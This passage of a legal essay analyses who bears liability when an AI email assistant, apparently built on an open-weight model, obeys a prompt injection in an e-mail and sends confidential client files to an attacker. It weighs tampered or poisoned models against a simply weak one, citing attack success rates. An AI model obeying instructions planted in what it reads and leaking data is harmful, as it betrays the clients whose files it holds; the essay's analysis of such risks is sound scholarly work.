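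The client's claim against the firm is much the same under all four findings. If the firm promised confidentiality, the client must prove the promise, the leak and the loss, but not why the model obeyed the e-mail. Without a promise, the client would probably have to show that the firm was careless. Under the EU's data protection rules, individuals whose data leaked must prove a breach of the rules and actual harm from it, while the firm must prove that its security was appropriate. The cause of the weakness matters mainly when the firm tries to recover its money, or when it can't pay the client in full.

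### A modifier who can be sued

Current law probably applies to both the modifier and the firm, regardless of any disclaimer in the licence. Proving that the modifier planted the weakness would not prove that the weakness caused this leak, because the original model might also have followed the instructions in the e-mail.

Let p₁ be the attack success rate with the altered copy and p₀ the rate with the original. If the tampering never made the model resist an e-mail that it would otherwise have obeyed, then

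probability that the tampering made the difference = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If Llama-3's PoisonedAlign scores are again treated as success rates, attacks succeed at a rate of 0.66 on the poisoned model and 0.39 on the clean one. The tampering then accounts for (0.66 − 0.39) / 0.66, or about 41%, of the successful attacks on the poisoned model. A claimant in a US civil case normally has to show that the tampering more likely than not caused the loss, which here would require it to have at least doubled the success rate. On these figures, the client could lose even after proving that the defendant sabotaged the model.

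The client's expert may be able to get better evidence by sending the actual e-mail to both models many times. If the copy obeyed in 95 of 100 trials and the original in 5, the probability of causation would be about 95%. A secret trigger in the e-mail would also make causation much easier to prove. A court might be more lenient about causation when the defendant meant to cause harm, but the client shouldn't count on it.

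If the modifier is known but has no money, the firm will probably pay. It could still win a judgment against the modifier but might collect very little.

### A modifier nobody can find

The client has the same claims against an anonymous modifier but doesn't know whom to sue. In the United States, the client could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over the account's records. Choi describes a similar dispute over the names of blood donors in contaminated-blood cases. US courts were split, with recent decisions more willing to order disclosure. Even if a court orders the host to disclose its records, they may not identify anyone.

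Suppose a court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the missing modifier and 30% to the firm. How much the client recovers then depends on who bears the modifier's 70%.

| Rule | Firm pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant pays only their own share | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the client can collect everything from either | $200,000 | Nothing, if the firm can pay |

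US states differ on which rule applies, and not all of them follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, the firm would pay both shares if its fault was failing to guard against this specific kind of deliberate attack. That fits a firm that ignored public warnings about prompt injection.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would allow joint and several liability among those who contribute to a frontier AI model. The bill would not treat the original developer as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model. It covers only the most advanced models, so it might not apply to the firm's model. If it did, a court would have to decide whether a small amount of poisoned fine-tuning was a substantial alteration.

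Joint liability also has critics. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the tort system encourages lawsuits against the richest party, who isn't always the most culpable. Here, the richest party would be the publisher or the host, which may have done nothing wrong.

Choi would hold hosts to a duty of care, with identity checks and vulnerability scans as possible minimum requirements. He argues that a host can perform some checks more cheaply than anyone else because it handles so many files. Under that rule, the client might have a claim against the host if an ordinary template check would have exposed the tampering. For now, the client would have to overcome the legal protections for hosts in both the EU and the United States.

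### A publisher with poisoned data

An honest publisher that trained on poisoned data is roughly like a manufacturer that supplied a faulty part. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the law on component suppliers to AI. It recommends considering each party's expertise, the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient, whether the supplier should have foreseen the use, and how much each party contributed to the harm.

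Most of these factors favour holding the publisher responsible. It has the greater expertise, can act at the earliest stage, and can easily foresee that people will build e-mail assistants. But it had no part in the decision to let this assistant open client folders and send messages. Under this approach, a court might reasonably divide the loss between the publisher and whoever made that decision.

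Current US law probably wouldn't hold the publisher liable for the client's loss. The client would have to prove that a careful publisher would have found the poisoned examples, and automatic filters missed them in some experiments. The type of loss is also an obstacle, because the client has no contract with the publisher. Choi explains that since the 1990s US courts have mostly left harm from software to contract law, particularly when the loss is purely financial.

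The firm has a licence agreement, but it excludes most liability. So if nobody can find the person who poisoned the dataset, the firm will probably pay and recover nothing. The client bears any loss the firm can't pay.

### A model that was simply weak

If nobody tampered with the model, only the firm, which decided what the assistant could open and send, would probably be liable under current law. The client doesn't have to prove anything about the model's training.

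There is still an argument for making the publisher pay something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that never has to pay will invest too little in prevention. A publisher that pays nothing for leaks has less reason to train its model against prompt injection. Choosing a standard is difficult because every model fails sometimes and more resistance can make a model less useful.

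This finding also shows the main danger of presuming fault from silence. A volunteer who only compressed the model, without publishing the settings, might have to pay for a weakness that was already in the original. To avoid this, the volunteer would have to repeat the compression exactly, perhaps years later and on a different computer. Since ordinary weakness is common and known tampering is rare, the presumption would probably be wrong more often than right.

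### What silence should count for

The person who changes a model can describe the change far more easily than anyone else can discover it, which is a good reason to count a failure to disclose against them when deciding who bears the loss. But a volunteer who modifies a model can't disclose what its publisher never revealed, so the law could reasonably expect modifiers to document only their own changes.

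A court should also hold a modifier's silence against them only on the question that the missing record would have answered. If a modifier published no settings, the court could require them to show that they only compressed the file. It would be unfair to also presume that their work caused the leak.

A rule like this wouldn't by itself make documentation anyone's job. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes a 2024 workshop that considered digital signatures and guidance for later users as possible precautions. It also warns that responsibility can be overlooked when so many people handle a model.

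### Whether free release lowers the duty

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that giving a model away doesn't remove the duty of care. He traces the opposite view to the discredited rule that charities didn't have to pay for harm they caused. Atkinson would also hold open and closed models to the same standards. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that US tort law applies unless another law overrides it, so publishing a model for free creates no automatic exemption.

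Wu, by contrast, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI to encourage its development, though he accepts that open release may increase misuse. Many open-weight models might not qualify because their publishers keep the training data secret. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns more generally that proposed restrictions and wider liability for developers would discourage open releases. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), however, point out that open release makes it harder to identify one responsible actor and lets companies shift losses from misuse to the public.

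Choi's comparison with food and blood donations offers a middle course. In the United States, people who donate food are generally liable only for gross negligence or bad faith, while blood banks face stricter standards. He suggests that the right rule for software depends on whether the bigger problem is too few contributions or too many poor ones. Compressed copies of popular models seem plentiful, so losing some careless contributions would probably do little harm. A gross negligence rule would still protect a volunteer who made an honest mistake. None of this should help someone who planted a weakness on purpose.

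### Whether choosing an undocumented model is a fault

Choi cites an older *Restatement* rule that a manufacturer choosing parts for its product must do "something more than a mere inspection". Nobody inspected the file, so a court could call the firm's employee careless, especially since the publisher's original was available.

Choosing the stranger's file matters legally only if it contributed to the leak. If the publisher had trained on poisoned data, or the original model was weak, a copy from the publisher's own account would have had the same weakness. The choice would then have made no difference, unless another model would have resisted the prompt injection in the e-mail. It matters more if someone who modified the model planted the weakness, because the original would not have had it.

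A documented history doesn't guarantee safety either. Choi recounts the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Its code was public and its original maintainer was known, but a contributor using an invented name spent years gaining trust, took over much of the project and added a backdoor. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely. The firm's more serious fault was giving an unchecked model access to client files without requiring anyone's approval. Running the same model file on a computer with no confidential data would have been a reasonable experiment.

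### Moving the loss by insurance or contract

A firm that expects to be held responsible can pay someone else to take over some of the risk. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between the original developer and a company building on its model can shift the risk of liability between them. But the contract doesn't bind the injured client, who can still sue the firm.

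AI vendors' indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses, seldom cover this kind of leak. Microsoft and Google have promised to defend paying customers of certain AI services against intellectual property claims, but those promises don't cover files that a hijacked assistant sends to an attacker. Free models usually come with no indemnity, and Meta's Llama licence requires users to indemnify Meta against outsiders' claims over their use of the model. If the client sued Meta over an assistant built on Llama, Meta could try to pass the cost to the firm. Apache 2.0 allows someone who redistributes a model to sell an indemnity, but only on their own behalf.

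Insurance is more promising, although ordinary business policies may not help. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Many general liability policies already excluded data leaks, so the firm's cyber policy probably matters more. Cyber policies often cover claims over leaked personal data, but some apply only if someone accessed a computer without authorisation. An insurer might argue that the assistant was authorised to open the files and send the message, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

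Specialist cover also exists. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* was written by someone who runs an AI insurance agency and says the agency benefits from demand for AI liability cover. Insurers could encourage better records by asking where a model came from and charging more if the customer doesn't know. Customers would have to answer accurately. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm that described a stranger's file as the publisher's official release could also lose its cover.

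Even valid insurance may not cover the whole loss. If the firm has $50,000 in assets and a policy that pays up to $100,000, a $200,000 judgment would leave the client $50,000 short.
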